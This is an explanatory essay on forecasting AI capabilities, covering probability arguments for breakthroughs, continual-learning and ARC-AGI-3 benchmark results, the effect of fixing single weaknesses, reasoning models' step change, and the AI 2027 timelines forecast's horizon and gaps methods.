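A bigger weakness in his argument is that an advance as large as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs. If there is an even chance that it is, the 25% falls to about 12%. Alexander also expects growing numbers of researchers to make up for the easiest ideas having already been found. But he says elsewhere in the essay that leading developers won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If so, the total number of researchers overstates the effort going into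 alternatives. He expects developers to try existing proposals once scaling stalls, and to find one that works after a few months of confusion. That could happen, but only if one of those proposals is good enough.

Erdil argues that four things are enough for an AI system to match the human brain on a mental task: a computer that performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, about $10^{24}$ operations of training (what such a computer would do in 30 years), as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers lack such an algorithm, but they already have the other three for most tasks. They reached the required amount of training only around 2023.

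Evolution found that algorithm, and physics limits how much useful computation evolution can have done. Erdil puts the limit at $10^{45}$ operations. He assumes that AI developers have spent up to $10^{30}$ so far, and that the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 powers of ten between the two. If their cumulative total grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, they cover three of the 15:

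$$P = \frac{\log_{10} 1000}{45 - 30} = \frac{3}{15} = 20\%$$

He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

The starting point makes little difference. Erdil thinks past computation could be as low as $10^{26}$, which gives a chance of 3/19, or 16%. The upper end matters more, because $10^{45}$ is a ceiling and evolution may have been extremely wasteful. If $10^{36}$ were certainly enough, the chance before halving would be 50%. The thousandfold growth may also be optimistic. It requires computing power to double about every seven months from March 2025, when Erdil wrote, until the end of 2030. Recent growth in spending and chip performance would support doubling every nine and a half months, which gives about 165-fold growth and a chance of 15%, or 7% after halving.

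Total computing power also may not measure the search at all. A large training run mostly repeats a known algorithm at greater scale, so it may test very few new ones. On the other hand, researchers don't search as blindly as evolution, and one good idea could shorten their search by many powers of ten. Erdil adds that developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, and that one trained model can serve every user. For these reasons he thinks the true probability is significantly above 10%, though he can't say by how much.

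Under Lindy's law, every year without an advance makes one less likely the following year. Under Erdil's assumption, by contrast, the odds improve with each failure. If a thousandfold increase in computing power fails, only 12 powers of ten are left to search, so the next thousandfold increase has a 25% chance of success and, if that fails too, the one after has a 33% chance. This favours Erdil's method as long as computing power grows exponentially and a larger total means a wider search. If spending levels off, each further power of ten takes about ten times as long as the last, so a long wait again makes an advance in the following year less likely.

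### Inventing, scaling up and deploying

A new idea takes time to become a useful product. The transformer dates from 2017 and ChatGPT from 2022. Alexander attributes most of that gap to scaling up, which companies have now done, so a developer that committed to a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enormous computing power. Reasoning models give his argument some support, since DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But developers made these models by training existing language models further. A replacement for the transformer would need training from scratch and a lot of new software, so it could easily take years.

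The forecasts also have different endpoints. Alexander's three years end with the invention, while Khoja's dates are for a public release. Newman's AGI has to be cheap enough to replace workers, and Karpathy's decade covers the whole job of making agents work. Comparing Alexander's date with Khoja's therefore requires adding at least several months to Alexander's.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks deployment can't come last, because some of the learning happens during it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his 2025 debate with Cotra, he argues that agents that book travel or shop will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers then have to wait for the data, and customers may not want to be test subjects. He also stresses the consequences of mistakes. A research tool that writes a bad report wastes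 some of the reader's time, but a shopping agent can spend its user's money on the wrong thing.

Ajeya Cotra answers that practice in games, code and simulations might transfer to real work. She thinks the missing abilities may be quite general ones, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. Once AI systems match people at these, they might become reliable without huge amounts of data for each job. As an illustration, she suggests that 10 million practice runs on video games could reduce the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000.

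This would help a lot with month-long software projects. A developer could collect 10,000 examples in a month if 10,000 clients took part at once, but could hardly find ten million clients. Feedback would still be slow. If the agent had to improve over 12 month-long rounds, each using the results of the last, it would take at least a year. AI companies can spend less time finding clients by using their own projects, so Narayanan's limit probably matters less for software than for law or medicine.

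Narayanan said he would change his mind if a developer, working mostly in a laboratory, built a real-world skill such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also change it if a general assistant available by 2026 could book flights and send emails well enough for people to want to use it. In April 2025 he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks partly support his view, because reliability on short tasks seems to have improved little. But the figures are inconclusive, because those agents were also improving without any of the slow learning in outside organisations that he describes.

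### Whether attention speeds up a fix

Forecasters often expect a quick fix when every large developer is working on a problem. Reasoning fits this pattern. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI released a reasoning model 18 months after GPT-4.

Agents that use a computer took much longer. Karpathy told Patel that he worked on one in OpenAI's early years, as part of a 2016 project called Universe. The agent was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which can already interpret a page well enough to be useful. Universe had the right goal, but Karpathy thinks nobody should have been working on it yet.

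Attention to a bottleneck is a good sign of a quick fix only when the methods, and whatever they depend on, already exist. Karpathy recalls that for two to four years almost everyone was applying reinforcement learning to games, which he now considers a misstep. Reasoning models came quickly because developers already had strong language models and plenty of problems whose answers a computer could check. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that hearing, by contrast, lags mainly because large companies have given it low priority, so more effort would probably help there.

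Continual learning has had plenty of attention since 2025. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reports. In mid-2026, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how far systems had come. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and scores higher if it makes fewer searches. An agent that learns how the database works should need fewer searches as it goes on. The database changes halfway through the task, so the agent also has to discard what is no longer true.

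To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question. If $r_{\text{with}}$ and $r_{\text{without}}$ are its average scores and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best system did about as well: Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a gain of 25.4% over six tasks when it kept the whole history in its context window. Systems designed to manage memory did no better. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 20.2% for the memory system Mem0 and 8.6% for another, ACE, which cost more than three times as much to run. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, so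 a bigger model did not clearly learn more, although the margins of error overlap.

This counts against the idea that a year of attention had nearly solved the problem, but the test has two limits. It left out methods that update a model's weights, the kind Khoja and Hiscott think a breakthrough might use. Nobody knows how large a gain is achievable on these tasks, so a 25% gain does not mean that systems are a quarter of the way to solving the problem. The test is more useful for checking the grade over time. If the gain climbs steadily over the next few generations of models without any new method, continual learning was an engineering problem. If it stays near 25% while scores for other abilities keep rising, Khoja and Hiscott were right that continual learning needs a breakthrough, and Khoja's dates depend on somebody finding one soon.

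## Estimating what changes when a bottleneck is fixed

If somebody solved continual learning next year, a forecaster would still have to estimate how much more AI systems could do, and the answer might be anything from slightly better assistants to the automation of whole occupations. In *The Shape of AI*, published in December 2025, Ethan Mollick argues for expecting a large gain. He and his co-authors had earlier coined the term "jagged frontier" for the way AI does some tasks superbly and fails at others that look no harder to people. One weak spot can make an otherwise excellent system useless for a job, so fixing it can suddenly enable the system to do the whole job.

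He calls such weak spots "reverse salients", a term he borrows from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical power. Hughes noticed that progress in power systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, and he named such problems after a stretch of an army's front line that has fallen behind the rest. Early direct-current networks, for example, could not send power far without heavy losses. Alternating current removed that limit, and one power station could then serve a whole region.

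Mollick's main example is the slide presentation. By 2025, language models had for over a year been able to pick out a book's main points, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, that could draw text and diagrams accurately. Google's NotebookLM began to produce each slide as a single picture, in almost any style. The summarising had hardly changed, but the slides were suddenly much closer to what people wanted.

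This is one user's demonstration rather than a measurement, and Mollick notes that people could not yet edit the slides. He also describes Nano Banana Pro as combining two advances, a better image model and a language model that directs it and looks things up. Image quality was the last thing missing, so the better images got credit for everything the two models could do together.

### The last few percent of a review

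His other example shows how much can depend on a small remainder. Cochrane reviews combine all the good studies on a medical question, and each can take a team more than a year. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system, otto-SR, that reproduced and updated 12 of them in two days, which would normally take about 12 work-years. It found 96.7% of the relevant articles in a separate test, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with their 79.7%.

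The system could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. Mollick says these cases caused less than 1% of the errors, but he thinks they were enough to rule out full automation. The other errors had different causes, so giving the system an email account would not remove the need for checking. The researchers had two people verify its output before relying on the new results.

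Even so, AI can greatly speed up a job that it cannot fully automate. Twelve work-years are about 3,000 working days. If an expert needed a week to check each review, the whole set would take 60 days of human work plus two days of computing, which is about 48 times faster. Removing the checks would make it another 31 times faster. A forecaster interested in how many reviews get written would therefore see the big change when AI takes over everything but the checks, while one interested in when reviewers lose their jobs would see it when the checks are removed.

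### A job with seven steps

A simple model shows when a fix produces a jump. Suppose a job has seven steps, each of which has to succeed, and failures are independent. The chance of finishing the job is the product of the seven chances:

$$P = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_7$$

The table starts with six steps at 98% and one at 20%, then adds a second weak step at 30%.

| Weak steps | Average step score | Chance of finishing the job |
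|---|---|---|
| One, at 20% | 87% | 18% |
| The same step raised to 95% | 98% | 84% |
| Two, at 20% and 30% | 77% | 5% |
| First raised to 95%, second still at 30% | 88% | 26% |
| Both raised to 95% | 97% | 82% |

With one weak step, the fix turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The average step score rises by only 11 points, so a benchmark that reports averages would show moderate progress. With two weak steps, the same fix raises success from 5% to 26%, and most employers would still not use the system.

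The fix multiplies the chance of success by 4.75 in both cases. But the highest success rate it can produce is the product of the other steps' success rates, which is 89% in one case and 27% in the other. A forecaster therefore needs to know how well a system does the rest of the job, which is often easier to find out than how the weakness will be fixed.

The order of the fixes also determines which one seems to matter, because the gain from each depends on whether the other has already been made. If developers fix the 20% step first, that adds 20 points, and fixing the 30% step then adds 56. If they fix the 30% step first, that adds 12 points, and fixing the 20% step then adds 64. People who judge the next fix by the last large gain may forget that several earlier fixes with small gains made it possible.

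The chance of success in a real job is often higher than the model predicts, because failed steps can be retried. If the system can tell when the weak step has failed, five attempts raise that step's success rate from 20% to 67% and the whole job's from 18% to 60%. A month-long software project includes steps where retrying works, such as writing a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, and steps where it works badly, such as making a design decision that turns out to be wrong three weeks later.

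### Whether general progress makes the weak spots irrelevant

*The Shape of AI* describes the opposite view, held by Tomas Pueyo, whose drawing of AI's growing abilities spread widely online. In his view, the abilities of humanity as a whole are roughly fixed, while those of AI are growing fast in all directions. AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that hardly matters once it runs the vending machine better than any person.

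The seven-step model can represent this too. Suppose general progress halves the failure rate of every step each year. Over three years, the weak step's success rate rises from 20% to 60%, 80% and then 90%, and the job's success rate rises from 18% to 56%, 78% and then 89%. Nobody has to work on the weak step in particular, and the gain is spread over all three years. But if the weak step stays at 20% while the others improve, three years of progress raise the job's success rate only from 18% to 20%.

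The disagreement is therefore about whether the weak areas improve as AI improves in general. Vision and hearing did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but lasting memory did not. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives reasons to expect other areas to lag. The success of some work, such as business strategy, is hard to verify, and other work depends on context nobody can paste into a prompt. For example, a colleague of Toner's at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, manages the centre's finances through several clumsy portals, with instructions that are sometimes out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. Work that faces hackers or military opponents is harder to hand over to AI than work where everyone cooperates, and physical work is harder to hand over than work on a screen.

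Toner thinks many of these areas are probably improving, and she doesn't claim that the others never will. She cares more about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. Pueyo could accept all of that and still be right about 2040. But for a forecast of the next two or three years, the delays matter more than the level that abilities eventually reach.

### One model with two scores

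GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games discussed earlier, provide an unusually direct test of what one fix can do. ARC Prize ran the same model with two harnesses, the software through which a model receives each game and sends back its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI built. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the scores for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

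| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gain is about 36 points. One fix can also change the value of another. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter, partly because the score was already close to 100%. Adding the benefit of extra reasoning measured in the Standard harness to the benefit of better context management would have given a predicted score well above 100%.

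The same kind of fix did less for a weaker model. OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, Sol also lost the oldest moves. When the harness kept Sol's reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

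OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on different games from those in the table, and the score depends on how few moves a player needs as well as whether it finishes. The results still fit the seven-step model. Memory was nearly Astra's only serious weakness on these games, but Sol evidently had others, so fixing memory left Sol far from the top.

When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and then switching to the Provider Adapter adds the other 37. If the adapter had come first and raised Sol's score by 25 points, as it did on the public games, switching to Astra would have added the other 67. Both calculations are correct, so how much of the 92-point difference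 is due to the adapter depends on which change is counted first.

OpenAI's products already used both settings before the test. Their users gained nothing when the score jumped, because the bottleneck was in the test. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. But a forecaster who predicts that fixing a weakness will transform real work should first check that the weakness exists in the products people use.

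### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models are a better test of how a fix affects many tasks, because there are now two years of data both before and after their introduction. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

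Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the first line was at 132.6 and the second at 137.3. On this evidence, reasoning models brought a jump of 4.7 points and faster progress afterwards.

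The step was worth about nine months of progress at the old pace, but the steeper slope soon mattered more. If we extend the old line to June 2026, it reaches about 144, while the new one reaches 162. Only a quarter of this 18-point difference comes from the step. A forecaster in September 2024 who measured the step correctly but assumed that progress would continue at the old pace would have missed the other three quarters.

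A closer comparison supports the step. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, made by training V3 further to reason, less than a month later. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index and R1 scores 139.7, and their intervals do not overlap. The gain looks smaller on METR's original tasks, where the time horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27, about half a doubling. The intervals there are wide, but the difference suggests that the same fix can have different effects on an index full of mathematics and on longer software tasks.

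The evidence that reasoning models caused the steeper slope is weaker. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, dates the acceleration to April 2024. Its 90% interval ends in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. The method may partly explain the early date, because it used two lines that had to meet and so could not represent a step. If we extend the newer pair of lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024, so a sudden step in September could look like a gentle bend several months earlier.

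But the models without reasoning also seem to have sped up. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months, from that model to GPT-4.5. The later gain is about 11 points a year, not far below the pace of the reasoning models. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that something other than reasoning was also improving.

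Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) names some candidates. In the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning after the main training stage and more computing power to produce each answer. The report tests eight curve shapes on four measures. The pair of separate lines predicted later results best overall on three of them (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), although several other accelerating curves also did well.

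The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not trained much for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reasoning models may therefore have removed a bottleneck in those fields and improved progress much less in others.

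### Measuring a fix in computing power

Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They ask how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same gain without the improvement. If $f(C)$ is the score of an ordinary model trained with compute $C$, and $f^{+}(C)$ is its score with the improvement, the compute-equivalent gain $G$ is the number that satisfies

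$$f(G \cdot C) = f^{+}(C)$$

Suppose ten times the training compute adds 20 points on some test, and teaching the model to use a calculator adds 14. Then $G = 10^{14/20}$, or about 5, meaning the calculator helps about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues looked at published results for techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. Most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

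DeepSeek's models allow a similar rough calculation. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took only about 18% more training compute than V3. R1's gain of 6.6 points equals about a year of progress at the old pace. In a year at that pace, developers typically increased compute four- or fivefold and also improved their algorithms, so compute alone would have had to grow even more to produce the same gain.

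The unit works only when more compute would eventually have produced the improvement. If a model can't remember yesterday's work no matter how large it is, no value of $G$ satisfies the equation. Forecasters most need estimates for weaknesses of this kind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made these gains part of a forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls them "unhobbling" because he thinks simple obstacles stop models from using abilities they already have. Past examples include training chatbots on human feedback and letting models reason step by step. He expected the next gains to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues that could learn about a company, work on a problem for weeks and use a computer as an employee does. He measured growth in compute and improvements in algorithms in powers of ten. He thought unhobbling mattered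 about as much but admitted that it was hard to put on the same scale.

Aschenbrenner's best-known chart extends a straight line from GPT-2, labelled as a preschooler, through GPT-4, labelled as a smart high-school student, to an automated AI researcher. Toner considers it the clearest example of someone expecting the unevenness in AI's abilities to go away. The chart plots ability as a single quantity, so it can't show a system that does a researcher's mathematics but keeps no memory of the project from one day to the next. His list of obstacles partly makes up for this, since it includes what would have to change, but his forecast still requires those changes to happen on time.

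### Counting the same fix twice

Anyone who adds the effect of a fix to a trend has to ask whether the trend already includes it. Developers have been removing weaknesses for as long as anyone has plotted AI progress, and a curve fitted to the results includes those gains. Suppose a measure would rise by $b_0$ a year with no major fixes, and that fixes have arrived at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, each adding $g$ on average. The slope of the fitted line is then

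$$b = b_0 + \lambda g$$

A forecaster who extends this line for $T$ years has already assumed fixes worth $\lambda g T$. If they expect fixes worth $G_T$ in that time, they should add only $G_T - \lambda g T$ to the trend. This correction can be negative, so someone who is convinced that no major weakness will be fixed in the next three years should forecast less progress than the trend shows.

On the capabilities index, the top score rose by 36.3 points in the 3.2 years between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. That is 11.2 points a year. Reasoning models added 4.7 points in September 2024, which accounts for about 1.5 points of the yearly rise. Extending the trend for three more years therefore already includes about 4.4 points for another step of that kind. A forecaster who assumes that a breakthrough in continual learning will bring as much as reasoning models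 did, and adds 4.7 points to the trend, counts nearly all of those points twice.

The answer depends on the data used. Epoch's line for reasoning models begins after the step, so its slope of 14 points a year excludes the step but includes every smaller fix since then. Adding 4.7 points for a new breakthrough is reasonable with this line, but it brings any given score forward by only four months. If the breakthrough also doubled the slope, the faster pace would add another 28 points over two years. The pace after a breakthrough is a larger uncertainty than the size of the jump, though forecasters tend to argue about the jump.

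The curve also leaves out some fixes entirely. METR's tasks, for example, give a system no chance to learn a job over several weeks, so METR's trend includes little or no past progress on lasting memory and would hardly change after a breakthrough. A forecaster can account for such a breakthrough when estimating when AI will do a client's month-long project, because the benchmark date left memory out. It would be a mistake to move the benchmark date earlier for the same reason.

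Aschenbrenner mostly avoids counting the gains from unhobbling twice, because he lists the change from raw text predictors to chatbots among the causes of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expects the next jump to include a similar change. A reader would count these gains twice by attributing the earlier jump entirely to compute and algorithms and then adding the benefits of agents to the next one.

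### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts examined the histories of dozens of technologies to see how often progress jumps far above its trend. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events with clear jumps of more than a century on at least one measure, and 53 with smaller or less certain jumps. Nuclear weapons were among the ten because they released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

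These counts show that large jumps happen, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of one in a typical trend, because the researchers went looking for jumps and followed up suggestions. Reasoning models were a very small jump on their scale, worth nine months of earlier progress, whereas AI Impacts was mainly interested in jumps of ten years or more. The jump is small by this measure partly because AI was already improving quickly. Ten years of progress at the old pace would be about 60 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Dolly 2.0, a weak open model from 2023.

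Erdil nevertheless expects many sudden gains over the next decade like the one that reasoning brought to mathematics. The index can still be fairly smooth because it averages over many abilities. For example, if AI can do each of 100 jobs only after developers fix its last weakness at that job, and those fixes are evenly spaced over ten years, the total rises steadily by ten jobs a year. People in a particular job would experience a sudden jump that they could not have predicted from the overall trend.

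The total jumps only if many jobs lack the same one ability and nothing else. If lasting memory were the last weakness in 40 of the 100 jobs, solving it would produce four years' worth of automation at once. If 40 jobs needed it but 35 of them also needed better judgement, solving it would automate only five. Most lists of missing abilities record how many tasks need each ability, but to predict a jump, a forecaster needs to know how many tasks need only that one.

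## Combining a trend and a list of gaps in the AI 2027 timelines forecast

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. One of them explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew of no good scenario that followed events from start to finish. The story's dates rest partly on a numerical forecast that extends a trend and lists gaps, the differences between what a benchmark tests and what a real job requires. The forecast assigns each gap a number of months, so we can see how much of the date comes from the trend and how much from the gaps.

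In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This definition doesn't require the system to decide which experiments to run. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimates. All the forecasters assumed no catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption to supplies.

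The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. The horizon method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do until the tasks are long enough to imply a superhuman coder. The gaps method predicts when AI will saturate a benchmark of research engineering, then adds the time needed to close each gap between the benchmark and the job.

### The horizon method

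The horizon method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run seven months and the 2.5 to 3.5 months that more recent data suggested. They disagreed widely about the horizon required.

Lifland thought an AI system would need to do tasks that take the best engineers six months. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed were less skilled than the best engineers and new to the code. To allow for this, he raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set the requirement at about a month and a half. He pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI system might outperform people long before its horizon reached ten years.

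Both forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance that the doublings would get faster even without any help from AI in research. In that case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$d \cdot \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}$$

months. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth, using their central estimates.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
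|---|---|---|
| Horizon required | 20,000 hours | about 250 hours |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10.0 |
| Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last | 37 months | 29 months |

Assuming accelerating rather than exponential growth halves Lifland's wait but shortens Jurkovic's by only about a third, because the saving grows with every doubling and Jurkovic's forecast needs fewer doublings. Both then add four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. Lifland's resulting date is July 2031 with exponential growth and July 2028 with accelerating growth.

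The model's own dates for the same two cases are earlier, September 2028 and January 2027, because the model assumes that AI will speed up AI research well before it can replace the engineers. In Lifland's forecast, this assumption brings the date forward by nearly three years on the exponential curve and a year and a half on the accelerating one. His overall median from the horizon method was August 2027.

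### The gaps method

Each research task in METR's RE-Bench, such as making code run faster, has a scoring function that an AI system can consult while it works. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. The median person scored 0.66 in that time, and the best AI system scored about 0.6. A logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0 reached 1.5 in 2026.

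They expected a system with that score to fall well short of a superhuman coder, so they defined a series of milestones, each harder than the last. They estimated the time between milestones in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The table gives each forecaster's median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| What the system must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
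| Time horizon: tasks of about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity: codebases over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops: vague instructions and no tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation: the exact work of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
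| Cost and speed: 30 times as many copies, 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| **Sum of medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The sums are useful for comparing the forecasters, but they are too low as estimates of the total time. The intervals stretch much further upwards than downwards, so a few gaps that take very long to close can make up most of the total. For example, Lifland's gap for feedback loops has a median of six months but a mean of about 21 months. The simulation also assumes that the gaps tend to be large or small together, since if one ability is hard to build, the others probably are too.

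The time-horizon gap is also estimated by extrapolating a trend. Lifland expected a system that had just saturated RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, and he estimated that closing the gap required a horizon of roughly 90 hours. At his median of three months per doubling, the required five or so doublings take about 15 months, close to the 18 in the table. This gap makes up 42% of Lifland's total and 49% of Jurkovic's, so a large part of the gaps method is the horizon method applied over a shorter range of horizons.

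The time-horizon gap makes up only 17% of FutureSearch's total. FutureSearch's estimate for that gap is the smallest of the three, but its total is the largest because its other gaps add 62 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. With Lifland's figures for the other gaps, FutureSearch's total would have been 37 months, less than his own. The forecasters disagree almost entirely about how hard it is to go from tidy benchmark tasks to real work.

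We can also use the table for the client's month-long software project, which has vague requirements and often a lot of old code. A system that had closed the first three gaps could probably do it. Closing them would take about 27 months of progress after RE-Bench on Lifland's figures and 42 on FutureSearch's, so the judged gaps matter a great deal even for a goal well short of a superhuman coder.

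### Where the months came from

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch later explained its longer estimates. Lifland had treated codebase size as something that doubles at a steady pace. METR's longer tasks involve proportionally more code, so he converted the jump to a bigger codebase into two doublings of about three months each. He then halved the result because nothing else about the task was getting harder. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of half a million differed in kind from anything in the data. Developers might need to generate artificial examples of such changes for training, which would take time.

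Feedback was the biggest disagreement. Lifland started with how much worse AI systems do on RE-Bench without repeated automatic scoring, and guessed that making up for this would take 1 to 18 months. He thought it covered 5% to 50% of the way to work that is very hard to evaluate, and that AI would already have crossed 50% to 90% of the gap by learning to do large projects. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

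$$\frac{4.2 \text{ months}}{0.16} \times 0.22 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

Each step is reasonable, but every number in it is a guess. Jurkovic's figure is harder to follow. One of his calculations implied 6 to 12 months, and in another, AI systems were 7 to 15 months behind on METR's messier tasks. But he entered a median of three months, partly because he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work.

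FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that relies this heavily on a score may do badly when nobody provides one. Schwarz adds that if a task takes a person six months, researchers can hardly collect examples or check results much faster than that. This resembles Narayanan's argument about learning on the job, and it would apply most strongly to the longest projects.

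The cost gap uses more data, though the forecasters still disagreed about it. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance was typically falling 50-fold a year, but FutureSearch expected something closer to tenfold. Lifland later found a mistake in his reasoning, which had treated cheaper and faster systems as equivalent to more and faster copies. After he corrected it, his data implied a gap of 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the source, instead of 6.9 months.

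These estimates are hard to check against results. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that no existing benchmark could show when AI has crossed most of the gaps, because AI will have saturated those benchmarks by then.

### The published dates and the coding error

| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon method, April 2025 | August 2027 | 2027 | none |
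| Gaps method, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Horizon method, May 2025 | February 2029 | none | none |
| Gaps method, May 2025 | March 2030 | none | none |

The intervals around these dates are very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the gaps method in April ran from December 2025 to after 2050. The story's date of 2027 was one of the most likely single years in every version, but earlier than the median in most of them.

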